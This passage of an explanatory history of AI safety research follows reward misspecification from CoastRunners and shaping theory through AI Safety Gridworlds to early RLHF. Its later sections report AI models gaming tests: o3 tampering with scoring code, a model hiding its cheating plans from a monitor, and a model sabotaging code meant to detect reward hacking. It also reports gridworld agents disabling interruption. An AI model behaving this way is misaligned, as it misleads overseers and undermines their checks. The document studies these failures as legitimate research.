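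### A sale, a book and a warning

In January 2014, a month after the first DQN paper, Google agreed to buy DeepMind for a reported £400 million. The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepMind's founders had pushed for an ethics board to set rules for how Google could use their technology. The founders included Legg, who in 2011 had called AI his main worry for the century. Google did not name the board's members, so outsiders could not judge whether it had any influence.

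That July, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence*. He argued that high intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, and that a machine pursuing almost any goal would find it useful to stay switched on and acquire resources. He and others had already made these arguments in academic papers, but the book reached far more people. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and an early investor in DeepMind, recommended it in August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

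Russell was harder for AI researchers to dismiss than a philosopher or a car manufacturer, because many of them had studied his textbook. In May 2014 he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned in a British newspaper that the creation of AI could be the biggest event in human history and also the last. In November he gave a more technical argument on Edge, a website for scientific essays. If a machine's objective depends on only some of the things it can change, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a program that sets a delivery van's speed and is scored only on arrival time will choose the top speed, because fuel use, noise and pedestrian safety do not affect its score. Even a very simple program can do this, but a more capable one has more ways to do damage.

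### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

AI researchers had discussed the long-term risks of their work before. In 2008 and 2009 their main professional association, the AAAI, held a panel on the subject. Most of the panel's members doubted that machines would rapidly improve themselves far beyond human level, but they recommended more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems.

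In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, hosted a conference in Puerto Rico that led to a funding programme. Tegmark had founded the institute in 2014 with Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype), Victoria Krakovna (then a doctoral student in statistics) and two others. With help from people at the conference, Russell and colleagues drew up the list of research priorities mentioned in the section on inverse reinforcement learning. An open letter supporting this research collected over 8,000 signatures. The signatories included DeepMind's founders and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, according to *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute's announcement of the grants that followed.

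Much of the list, including unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, had little to do with superintelligence. It set out four problems for computer scientists: proving that a system meets its specification, making sure the specification is what people want, keeping out attackers, and keeping the ability to correct the system once it is running. Russell and colleagues also expected very capable reinforcement learning agents to try to manipulate or take over their reward signals. They compared this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people start aiming for it.

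Russell and colleagues did not claim that such agents were likely to arrive soon, but argued that even a small chance justified some research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. Confident predictions that something is impossible have also often been wrong. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called atomic energy "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell and colleagues rejected critics' description of their agenda as "anti-AI". Signing the letter meant endorsing research, not an estimate of the danger, so we cannot tell from the signatures how many researchers expected a catastrophe.

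The acknowledgements in the priorities paper show that the two fields were already in contact. They list Leslie Kaelbling, who co-wrote the 1996 survey of reinforcement learning; Demis Hassabis of DeepMind; Hibbard, who had written about wireheading; and Michael Osborne, who wrote about it later.

### The 2015 grants

After the conference, Musk pledged $10 million to the institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. He said he was acting on the view of leading AI researchers that safety was important. The institute invited proposals for the first $6 million and received nearly 300.

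The other donor was Open Philanthropy, a funder set up by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. Its staff read the first-round applications with the help of Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, and concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals without funding, so it added $1,186,000. Its money was more flexible than Musk's. The institute had to spend Musk's donation in three equal yearly parts, which made it hard to use the full amount if any project lasted only one or two years.

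The July 2015 announcement gave a planned total of about $7 million for 37 recipients. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later account, puts the amount awarded at $6.5 million. The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for a policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge under Bostrom. Four grants for meetings and education totalled about $450,000. The rest of the $6.5 million, roughly $4.5 million, was for 32 research projects, or about $140,000 each for up to three years.

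At least five of the 37 project descriptions mention reinforcement learning or its inverse:

| Recipient | Role of reinforcement learning in the project |
|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Extending inverse RL to a cooperative game between a person and a machine |
| Thomas Dietterich | Making RL agents cautious about things their designers did not anticipate |
| Daniel Weld | Giving planning and RL agents ethical constraints, to prevent harmful side effects |
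| David Parkes | Designing economic rules for groups of agents, including RL agents |
| Kaj Sotala | Asking how far RL shapes the concepts and values that people develop, as part of work on teaching moral concepts to AI systems |

Owain Evans's project could be counted as a sixth. He planned to infer people's preferences from their choices while allowing for procrastination and poor planning, which is inverse reinforcement learning, although his abstract does not use the term. Only his project and Russell's centred on inverse RL. Weld cited DQN's Atari results as a reason to worry about side effects, so DQN had already appeared in the safety literature. Brian Ziebart had developed the maximum-entropy form of inverse RL, but his grant was for a way to make prediction programs less confident in unfamiliar situations.

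The remaining projects ranged from mathematical proofs about software to financial markets and the control of weapons. Deep learning was also scarce. Open Philanthropy suggested that the small budgets might be one reason. Based on comments from first-round reviewers, the institute had advised finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between rounds, and Open Philanthropy did not have the chance to ask them why.

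The grants did more for reinforcement learning than the number of abstracts suggests. The institute's selection of 43 resulting publications includes *Safely Interruptible Agents* and the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, though it does not show how much of either paper the grants funded.

The money also paid for meetings. In the spring and summer of 2016, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held a 22-day series of talks and workshops that drew over 50 people from 25 institutions. Jan Leike and Tom Everitt, who had both studied under Hutter, attended the workshop on specifying preferences, as did David Krueger from Montreal's deep-learning institute. Krakovna attended an earlier workshop on making AI systems understandable. She, Leike and Everitt all later worked on safety at DeepMind. They might well have done so without the workshops, but the attendance lists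 show that AIXI theorists and deep-learning researchers were discussing the same problems before either large laboratory had much of a safety team.

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the selection but thought the research might turn out not to be useful. It also found that the institute had trouble being both a partner, who needed to point out weak proposals, and a fundraiser, who had a reason to make them look strong. The first round contained significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute's figures had implied.

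### OpenAI, Berkeley and DeepMind

In December 2015, Musk, the investor Sam Altman and several researchers founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. Its backers pledged $1 billion, about 150 times the institute's total grants, but OpenAI later reported receiving only about $130 million in donations. The co-founders included Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on the 2012 ImageNet network and became research director, and John Schulman, who had developed TRPO at Berkeley. The founders said they wanted AI to benefit everyone, not only its owners. Musk has since said that he wanted a counterweight to Google because he thought it took safety too lightly.

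OpenAI was founded both to build advanced AI and to make it safe, and much of its early research was on reinforcement learning. Its safety researchers could therefore work with people who trained the newest agents, but the organisation was also trying to make such agents more capable.

In the spring of 2016 Russell taught a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI" with Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. In August he launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Its senior researchers included Dragan, Abbeel and Satinder Singh, a reinforcement learning specialist at the University of Michigan who had been Barto's doctoral student. The centre let doctoral students work on safety within a university department.

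DeepMind's safety team grew out of the interests of people already in the company, such as Legg and Orseau. In a 2018 interview published by Wiblin and Harris, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Leike recalled that the team was "very small" when he applied and that all three founders interviewed him. The team was still short of people at the time of the interview. He thought the field lacked people who had research experience in machine learning and also wanted to work on safety, and that money was no longer the main obstacle.

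### Five careers

Five of the best-known researchers who joined OpenAI or DeepMind in this period had taken different routes:

| Researcher | Doctorate | Early involvement in safety | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | Reinforcement learning, Berkeley | Co-author of a 2016 research agenda | OpenAI, 2015 |
| Jan Leike | Theory of reinforcement learning, Australian National University | Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 2016 | DeepMind, about the end of 2016 |
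| Dario Amodei | Biophysics, Princeton | A discussion with the funder Holden Karnofsky, 2011 | OpenAI, 2016 |
| Paul Christiano | Theoretical computer science, Berkeley | A paper with MIRI researchers, 2014 | OpenAI, 2017 |
| Victoria Krakovna | Statistics, Harvard | Co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, 2014 | DeepMind, 2016 |

Schulman is the clearest case of someone who came to safety from reinforcement learning. He was already known for TRPO when he, Amodei, Christiano and others wrote the 2016 agenda, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Christiano and Krakovna, by contrast, were working on AI risk before they did any well-known work on RL, and they took up RL experiments to study that risk. Christiano also received one of the 2015 grants, to study systems guided by what a human operator would have done if consulted.

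Amodei also encountered the arguments about AI risk before he worked on machine learning, but he was sceptical of them. In May 2011 he joined a call between Tallinn and Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, about whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is an edited paraphrase of the call. Karnofsky said that designing safety tools so early was like designing Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of dying in an AI disaster at 10 percent or more, and he later compared safety work to defusing a bomb.

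Amodei questioned the bomb comparison. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what people expected, and trying to defuse it might set it off. He found the idea of "friendly AI" so vague that it might not apply to whatever people eventually built. He also suggested that research at companies such as Google or Facebook could change everyone's view of intelligent systems. These doubts are a good reason to study existing learning systems, as Amodei later did. Four years after the call, all three men were involved in the same grants programme. Tallinn had helped to found the institute that ran it, Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, and Amodei was advising on the applications.

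Leike is harder to classify because the order of his jobs does not show whether his interest in reinforcement learning or in safety came first. He wrote his doctorate under Hutter on the theory of reinforcement learning. He then went to Oxford to continue working on theory, but left after about six months because he had come to think that experiments were more valuable. He told Wiblin and Harris that few people were doing experimental safety work and that he found the problems easier to approach through experiments. He still wanted others to pursue the theory.

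Leike said safety questions were ordinary machine learning questions and needed the same tools. His examples included how an agent can explore without doing irreversible damage, and why agents trained with different random seeds perform so differently. Henderson and colleagues had treated the second problem as a question of sound scientific method, but it is also a question of safety for anyone who has to rely on an agent.

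Most of these five came to deep RL through an interest in safety, but they are prominent and not a representative sample. Russell, Abbeel and Legg had worked on RL or inverse RL for years before safety research had substantial funding.

### Three kinds of doubt

Andrew Ng, who had written the first inverse RL algorithms with Russell, thought concern about hostile machines was premature. In March 2015 he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, and Amodei was developing speech recognition in his laboratory. At a conference in California that month, Ng compared working on the problem to working on overpopulation on Mars. He argued that nobody can do useful work on a problem so far in the future, because nobody knows what form it will take. Amodei and Legg had both said something similar in 2011.

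Russell later replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. The reply is persuasive if people are trying to build such machines, as DeepMind was, but it does not show that anyone in 2015 knew which research would help. Ng's objection is weaker against work on reward misspecification, which researchers can study in small existing agents.

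In 2011 Littman doubted that a machine could suddenly become far more intelligent than people. Sutton's objection is different, since he expects machines to surpass people. In a 2023 talk on "AI succession", he argued that people should prepare for machines to take over and should not fear or resist it. He has also argued against centralised control of AI, and favours cooperation between people and machines with different goals. His disagreement with Russell is therefore largely about values, and experiments on reward functions cannot settle it. Russell wants machines to serve human preferences, while Sutton thinks intelligent machines could be worthy successors with goals of their own.

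Barto, Sutton's former supervisor, takes a different view. When the two received the Turing Award in March 2025, Barto criticised companies for releasing AI software to millions of people without safeguards, which he compared to testing a bridge by letting people use it. He had written about badly chosen rewards in 2019, but this warning was about ordinary engineering practice, and it applies whether or not an AI system ever tries to control its reward.

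### Philanthropy and close networks

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues criticized the community around this research in an ethnographic study of AI safety, published in the journal *First Monday*. They described the community as close-knit and rooted in concern for the very long-term future and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Its members meet through online forums and career advice, and its donors pay for research, forecasting and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argued that these activities reinforce one another, so that shared moral convictions influence what the community accepts as knowledge.

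The events of 2015 to 2017 give this argument some support. Dietterich, Parkes, Heather Roff, Francesca Rossi and Bart Selman had commented on the research priorities before they received grants to pursue them, and Russell was the lead author. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

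However, a panel of experts chose the 2015 recipients, and Open Philanthropy thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor established safety researchers. Those who had commented on the priorities included prominent computer scientists who would have been plausible candidates anyway. The papers on interruptible agents and cooperative inverse RL both passed review at established conferences, and anyone can check the calculation that shows Sarsa learning to avoid an interruption, whoever paid for it. Funding probably had more influence on which questions people studied than on what they found. A donor worried about superintelligence had more reason to pay for work on off switches than on, for instance, bias in hiring software.

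## The boat race and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described the best-known example of a wrong reward in *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a blog post about a single video game. Reinforcement learning researchers had met the same problem in the 1990s and had proved a theorem about one way to avoid it. Six months before the post, Amodei and five others had published a list of ways such accidents can happen.

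### A boat that never finished the race

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that agents with high scores would also race well, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for agents that play racing games.

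The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players. OpenAI added that nobody could score as much by completing the course normally.

The learning algorithm had worked correctly. It looks for the policy with the highest return, and here the return came from the score. A normal race offers a limited number of targets and then ends, whereas the three targets in the lagoon keep reappearing. The corridor in the first section had the same fault, because a bonus of 0.3 for reaching B made pacing between A and B worth more than reaching the goal. A better algorithm would only have circled more efficiently. The mistake was to assume that the score measured racing,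 and it could not be detected from the score alone, because a result 20 percent above human level looks like a success.

Clark and Amodei suggested that the agent could imitate human players, that people could rate its races, or that it could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish it. They saw a risk in the last approach, because an agent that has played many games where the penalty for leaving the road is small might treat leaving the road as minor even where it is dangerous. The post doesn't report how many agents they trained or how many of them found the lagoon, so it shows that an agent can find it but not how often this happens.

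### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm, at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, had already run into the problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They used Sarsa(λ), which is Sarsa with the eligibility traces described in the TD-Gammon section, to teach an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that rides at random hardly ever reaches a distant goal, so they added rewards along the way. This is called shaping, a term from animal training, where trainers reward each small step towards a trick.

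In Randløv and Alstrøm's first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal. They wrote that this behaviour was "actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

Klassen (2016) illustrates the mistake with simple arithmetic in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of university slides. Every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1. An agent that goes forward and back forever gains 1 each round trip, and without discounting, its total eventually exceeds anything it could earn by reaching the goal.

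The evolved Atari players that exploited flaws in their games, mentioned in the section on deep Q-networks, are a similar case. Mnih and colleagues did not discuss them as a safety problem in 2013.

### Bonuses that cancel out

A year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can add safely. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

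F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

or the discount times the next potential minus the current one. Adding this bonus to the reward never changes which policies are optimal.

The reason is easiest to see by adding up the discounted bonuses along a path from s₀ to sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The last term shrinks to zero with γⁿ if the path goes on forever, and it is zero if the path ends at a goal whose potential is zero. The bonuses therefore add up to −Φ(s₀) on every route, so circling cannot increase the total.

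In the corridor, let the potential of B be 0.3 and that of A and the goal be 0, with a discount of 0.9:

| Step | The bonus that failed | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.27 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 |
| B to goal | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 |

Going from A to B and back now gives a total reward of 0.27 + 0.9 × (−0.3) = 0. Walking straight to the goal, which has its own reward of 1, gives 0.27 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.9, the same as without the bonus.

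The proof takes the Bellman equation for the original reward and subtracts Φ(s) from both sides. The result can be written as

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [ R + F(s, s′) + γ maxₐ′ (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

because the γΦ(s′) in the bonus cancels the one in the last term. This is the Bellman equation for the new reward, R + F, and its solution is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Within each state, every action has lost the same amount, so the best action is still the best.

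The ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state, but a designer who knew those values would have nothing left to learn. A rough estimate can still help. In one test, on a grid where moves succeeded 80 percent of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps to the goal by dividing the distance by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

Wiewiora later proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials as its first value estimates. Safe shaping therefore acts as an initial guess about values, which experience can correct if it is poor.

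Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of bonus may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the problem. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this second result needs an extra assumption about the environment and that Porteus published the main result in 1975, in work on dynamic programming.

DeepMind (2020) explained the CoastRunners result as shaping without a potential. This fairly describes why circling scored well, but the theorem alone would not have fixed the game. It guarantees that potential-based bonuses preserve the best policy for an underlying reward, and by OpenAI's account the score contained no reward for finishing. With only potential-based bonuses, every way of steering the boat would have been equally good, so someone would still have had to specify a reward for finishing.

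### The cleaning robot's five problems

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) looked for the general causes of such mistakes. When the paper appeared in June 2016, Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. Their co-authors were Schulman, Christiano and Stanford's Jacob Steinhardt. The six thought talk of superintelligence often led to imprecise speculation, so they wrote about accidents with ordinary machine learning, meaning harmful behaviour the designer did not intend. Their running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

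| Problem | What the robot might do | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | The objective is wrong |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess | The objective is wrong |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't ask about every object | The right objective is too expensive to check often |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | The robot causes harm while learning |
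| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning materials in an office | The robot learned in a different setting |

A robot rewarded only for tidying has no reason to avoid breaking a vase, and no designer can list everything it should leave alone. Designers could penalise all change, but the robot would then also try to stop people from changing anything. They could avoid this by penalising only differences from what would have happened if the robot had stood still, but standing still is not safe for a robot carrying a heavy box.

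Amodei and colleagues took the idea of "empowerment", a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect its future, from earlier RL research. Others had rewarded agents for empowerment to make them explore. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising it instead, but saw that this would not work without changes. Empowerment is measured in bits of control, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. A penalised robot might also smash a vase so that it could not break it later. The paper also pointed to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, since a side effect is only a problem if somebody minds it.

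The section on reward hacking built on the theory of wireheading, including Ring and Orseau's delusion box, and added causes that don't require an agent to tamper with anything. A cleaning robot may see only part of the office. A network that judges cleanliness may give a high score to a strange input. A designer who notices that good cleaning uses more bleach may reward the use of bleach, and the robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Among its evidence that the problem is widespread, the paper cited an evolutionary program that was supposed to produce a timekeeping circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

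None of the proposed remedies was complete. Capping rewards eliminates rare, enormous ones, but a robot that closes its eyes can still earn the maximum. Using several measures at once fails if the same trick works on all of them. Designers could also plant loopholes as "trip wires" and stop any agent that used one, though a capable agent might recognise them and cheat somewhere else.

For scalable oversight, the paper proposed training an agent that sees its reward in only some episodes but has to do well in all of them. Actor-critic methods already train a network to predict returns, so learning to fill in the missing rewards looked feasible. The paper suggested testing whether an Atari agent given very few direct rewards could work out that the number on the screen is its score. It also drew on hierarchical RL, which Dayan and Hinton had proposed in 1993. A top-level agent sets tasks for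 lower-level agents and rewards them for completing them, so people would need to check only the top level.

Of the five problems, safe exploration drew most directly on earlier RL work, and Amodei and colleagues called it arguably the most studied. An agent following the ε-greedy rule explores by choosing actions at random, including dangerous ones. Suppose it does this on one step in ten, and one of its five actions is always fatal. Even if it never chooses that action on purpose, it has a 2 percent chance of dying on each step and only a 13 percent chance of surviving 100 steps. Researchers had already tried giving more weight to the worst outcomes, learning from demonstrations (as Abbeel and Ng did with helicopters) and keeping the agent in states from which it could recover. Engineers also wrote fixed rules, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it came too close to the ground.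 Such rules work if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them.

Distributional shift was the problem that drew the least on RL. Its methods came mostly from statistics and econometrics, and its main example came from speech recognition, which Amodei had worked on at Baidu. A system trained on clear speech often transcribes noisy speech wrongly and with high confidence. An RL agent could reduce its uncertainty, for instance by moving closer to the speaker, but Amodei and his coauthors knew of little research on this.

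The paper reported no experiments, but it gave machine-learning researchers problems they could test on existing systems and suggested how to begin. Its scheme sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases and found aspects of those cases that the scheme does not cover well. The criticism is reasonable because an accident can also depend on who deploys a system and whether anyone can challenge its decisions.

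### Hidden scores in small grids

In November 2017 DeepMind's safety researchers turned several of these problems into tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presented nine environments covering eight safety problems, with two environments for reward gaming. Each environment is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. In most of them, the agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal.

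Each environment also has a second score, the performance function, which measures what the designers want. The agent never sees it. In four of the problems it is the same as the reward, and the only difficulty is earning that reward under awkward conditions. In the other four the two scores differ, as they did in CoastRunners.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep RL agents. One was A2C, the version of A3C in which the copies wait for one another, and the other was Rainbow, the improved DQN. Both learned to earn high rewards in the five environments where the scores differ, mostly in the wrong way:

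| Environment | What the designers wanted | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | To ignore a button that disables interruptions | A2C pressed the button, Rainbow did not |
| Side effects | To push a box only where it can be moved back | Both ignored where the box ended up |
| Absent supervisor | To avoid a forbidden tile at all times | Both crossed it when the supervisor was away |
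| Boat race | To sail round a track | Both went back and forth over one tile |
| Tomato watering | To water the plants | Both put on a bucket that made every plant look watered |

The boat race is a small copy of CoastRunners. The boat earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 for every step. Stepping off an arrow tile and back onto it therefore gains 3 − 2 = 1 every two steps, or 50 over an episode of 100 steps. Sailing round the track earns the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer laps. Leike and colleagues pointed out that this reward isn't based on a potential. But a potential that depends only on the boat's position can't reward laps either, because each lap ends where it began and the bonuses cancel. The designer would have to include the number of completed laps in the state.

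The off-switch result agreed with Orseau and Armstrong's theory, which predicts that Q-learning agents will not learn to avoid interruptions. To get this result, the team had to alter Rainbow's code slightly so that when an interruption overrode the agent's choice, the update used the action the agent actually took.

Another environment put Q-learning at a disadvantage. The agent can drink whisky for a reward of 5, after which 90 percent of its moves are random and it has trouble reaching the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky, because Q-learning values each state as if the agent will make no more random moves. A version of Rainbow that used Sarsa's update learned to avoid the whisky. Q-learning's values leave out future random moves for the same reason that interruptions don't affect them, so neither update rule is safer in general.

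The agents also did badly on safe exploration and distributional shift. Both agents walked into the water more than 100 times while learning to cross an island to a goal. When the researchers moved a bridge over lava by one cell after training, the average return fell to −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C, and some agents ran straight into the lava.

These averages leave out the worst quarter of the 20 training runs, so they overstate how well the agents performed. This matters little for the five environments in the table, where the agents failed because they had learned to earn the reward. Leike and colleagues expected those failures, since neither algorithm can discover a score it never receives.

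### Language models on the same grids

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on text versions of the nine environments. The prompts showed the grid and the available moves but did not mention the goal or the rewards. In the boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini moved back and forth over one arrow tile, as the 2017 agents had, and continued after writing in its reasoning that it was oscillating. A reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3 completed full laps.

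This first experiment is weak evidence of reward hacking, because GPT-5-mini, the model that went in a loop, scored lower than Qwen3 on both the visible reward (9.4 against 24.1) and the hidden score (12.7 against 48.4). A non-reasoning version of Qwen3 improved from −9 to 22 on the hidden score once the prompt told it to complete laps. In the absent supervisor test, all four models took the forbidden short cut whether or not the supervisor was there, which looks more like a failure to understand the penalty than like cheating. The reasoning version of Qwen3 accepted interruptions, which was the desired result, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect.

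The second experiment gives better evidence. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train smaller Qwen models on four of the environments. Before training, these models scored badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score, with no comparable gap between the two. After training, the two largest models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0 in the boat race. In the absent supervisor environment, the largest reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves, credit for individual steps and a bonus for unpredictability did not solve the problem in the cases they tested. Çağatan and Zhao trained the largest model on these two environments for over 100 steps but stopped before its scores fully settled.

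They described the cause as a failure of exploration. The models were good enough to find a nearby reward at once, and training strengthened that habit before the models had tried anything else. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the boat race a lap earns no more than the loop, and when the supervisor is away the safe path earns less than the short cut. Even if a model had tried both, the visible reward would not have led it to change its behaviour.

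### Coding models that cheat on tests

In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model had learned during training to pass programming tests without solving the problems. It often stated its plan to cheat in its written reasoning, so a second model reading that reasoning could detect the cheating. When the researchers penalised the model for writing such plans, it continued to cheat but stopped mentioning the plans.

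METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, found similar behaviour in finished models. In June 2025 it reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that timed or scored its work. In a larger set of tasks, the figure was below 1 percent. One difference was that o3 could see the scoring code in the first set. METR also asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted such behaviour, and each time it answered no. The boat in CoastRunners had no information about what its designers wanted, whereas o3 could describe the user's intention correctly and still act against it.

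In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else changes when a model learns to cheat. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with RL on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When they asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of cases.

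When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the model had learned from its training text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission to cheat broke the association. Because they supplied the cheating methods and chose the vulnerable tasks, the study does not show how often such misbehaviour would arise in normal training.

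### Are these ordinary bugs?

OpenAI could have rewarded finishing the race, and Randløv and Alstrøm could have penalised riding away from the goal. A sceptic could therefore call every one of these cases a programming mistake with a simple correction. Amodei and colleagues considered this objection in 2016 and answered that wrong objectives have common causes, such as goals the agent can only partly observe, which make the right objective hard for even a competent designer to choose. They accepted that designers of the relatively simple systems of the time could often correct such errors without much harm.

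The objection is convincing for the boat and the bicycle, where anyone watching could see the fault and one more line in the reward would probably have fixed it. It is less convincing as a general answer, because a fault caused by a wrong reward, unlike most bugs, may get worse with more training. Leike and colleagues observed that an agent has a reason to overcome ordinary obstacles, since doing so brings more reward, but has no reason to correct a reward that is too generous. A weak agent might never have found the lagoon, so testing a reward on weak agents can't establish that it is safe for strong ones.

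The Anthropic study adds a second difference. Repairing a faulty test stops a model from exploiting it, but does not undo what the model has already learned from being rewarded for cheating. After MacDiarmid and colleagues trained the model further with human feedback, it behaved well in ordinary conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own.

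## Learning a reward from human comparisons

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents without a hand-written reward function. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had a person watch pairs of short video clips of the agent and pick the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and its output served as the agent's reward. The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT in 2022.

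Learning a reward from human comparisons suits tasks where people can recognise good performance but cannot specify or demonstrate it. Inverse reinforcement learning needs an expert to copy, which rules out tasks such as a backflip by a one-legged robot, because nobody can demonstrate the movement.

### Forerunners

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had already trained agents on human approval. A person watched the agent and pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent learned to predict these signals and took the action with the highest predicted approval. It did not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed the trainer had considered an action's consequences.

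In Knox and Stone (2009), *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, nine people trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. Two methods that searched for good policies without human help had learned nothing after 500 games, but after several thousand they cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so the same behaviour earns less approval later.

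A comparison avoids that last problem, since the person only has to say which of two behaviours is better. In 2011 two groups used such judgements in reinforcement learning. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues trained agents on rankings of actions instead of numerical rewards. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, a robot showed an expert one behaviour after another, and the expert ranked each against the earlier ones. The motivation for this second paper was swarm robotics, where an expert can see whether the swarm is doing the right thing but can't say what reward each robot should get.

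*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the number of rankings needed by choosing to show the behaviour whose ranking was likely to help most. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn to drive an underpowered car up a steep hill and to set drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. On both tasks, the method needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which had started with an expert demonstration. However, a program with a fixed rule did the ranking, so the experiment did not test how well the method copes with human mistakes. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used comparisons between shorter runs of two policies from the same starting state.

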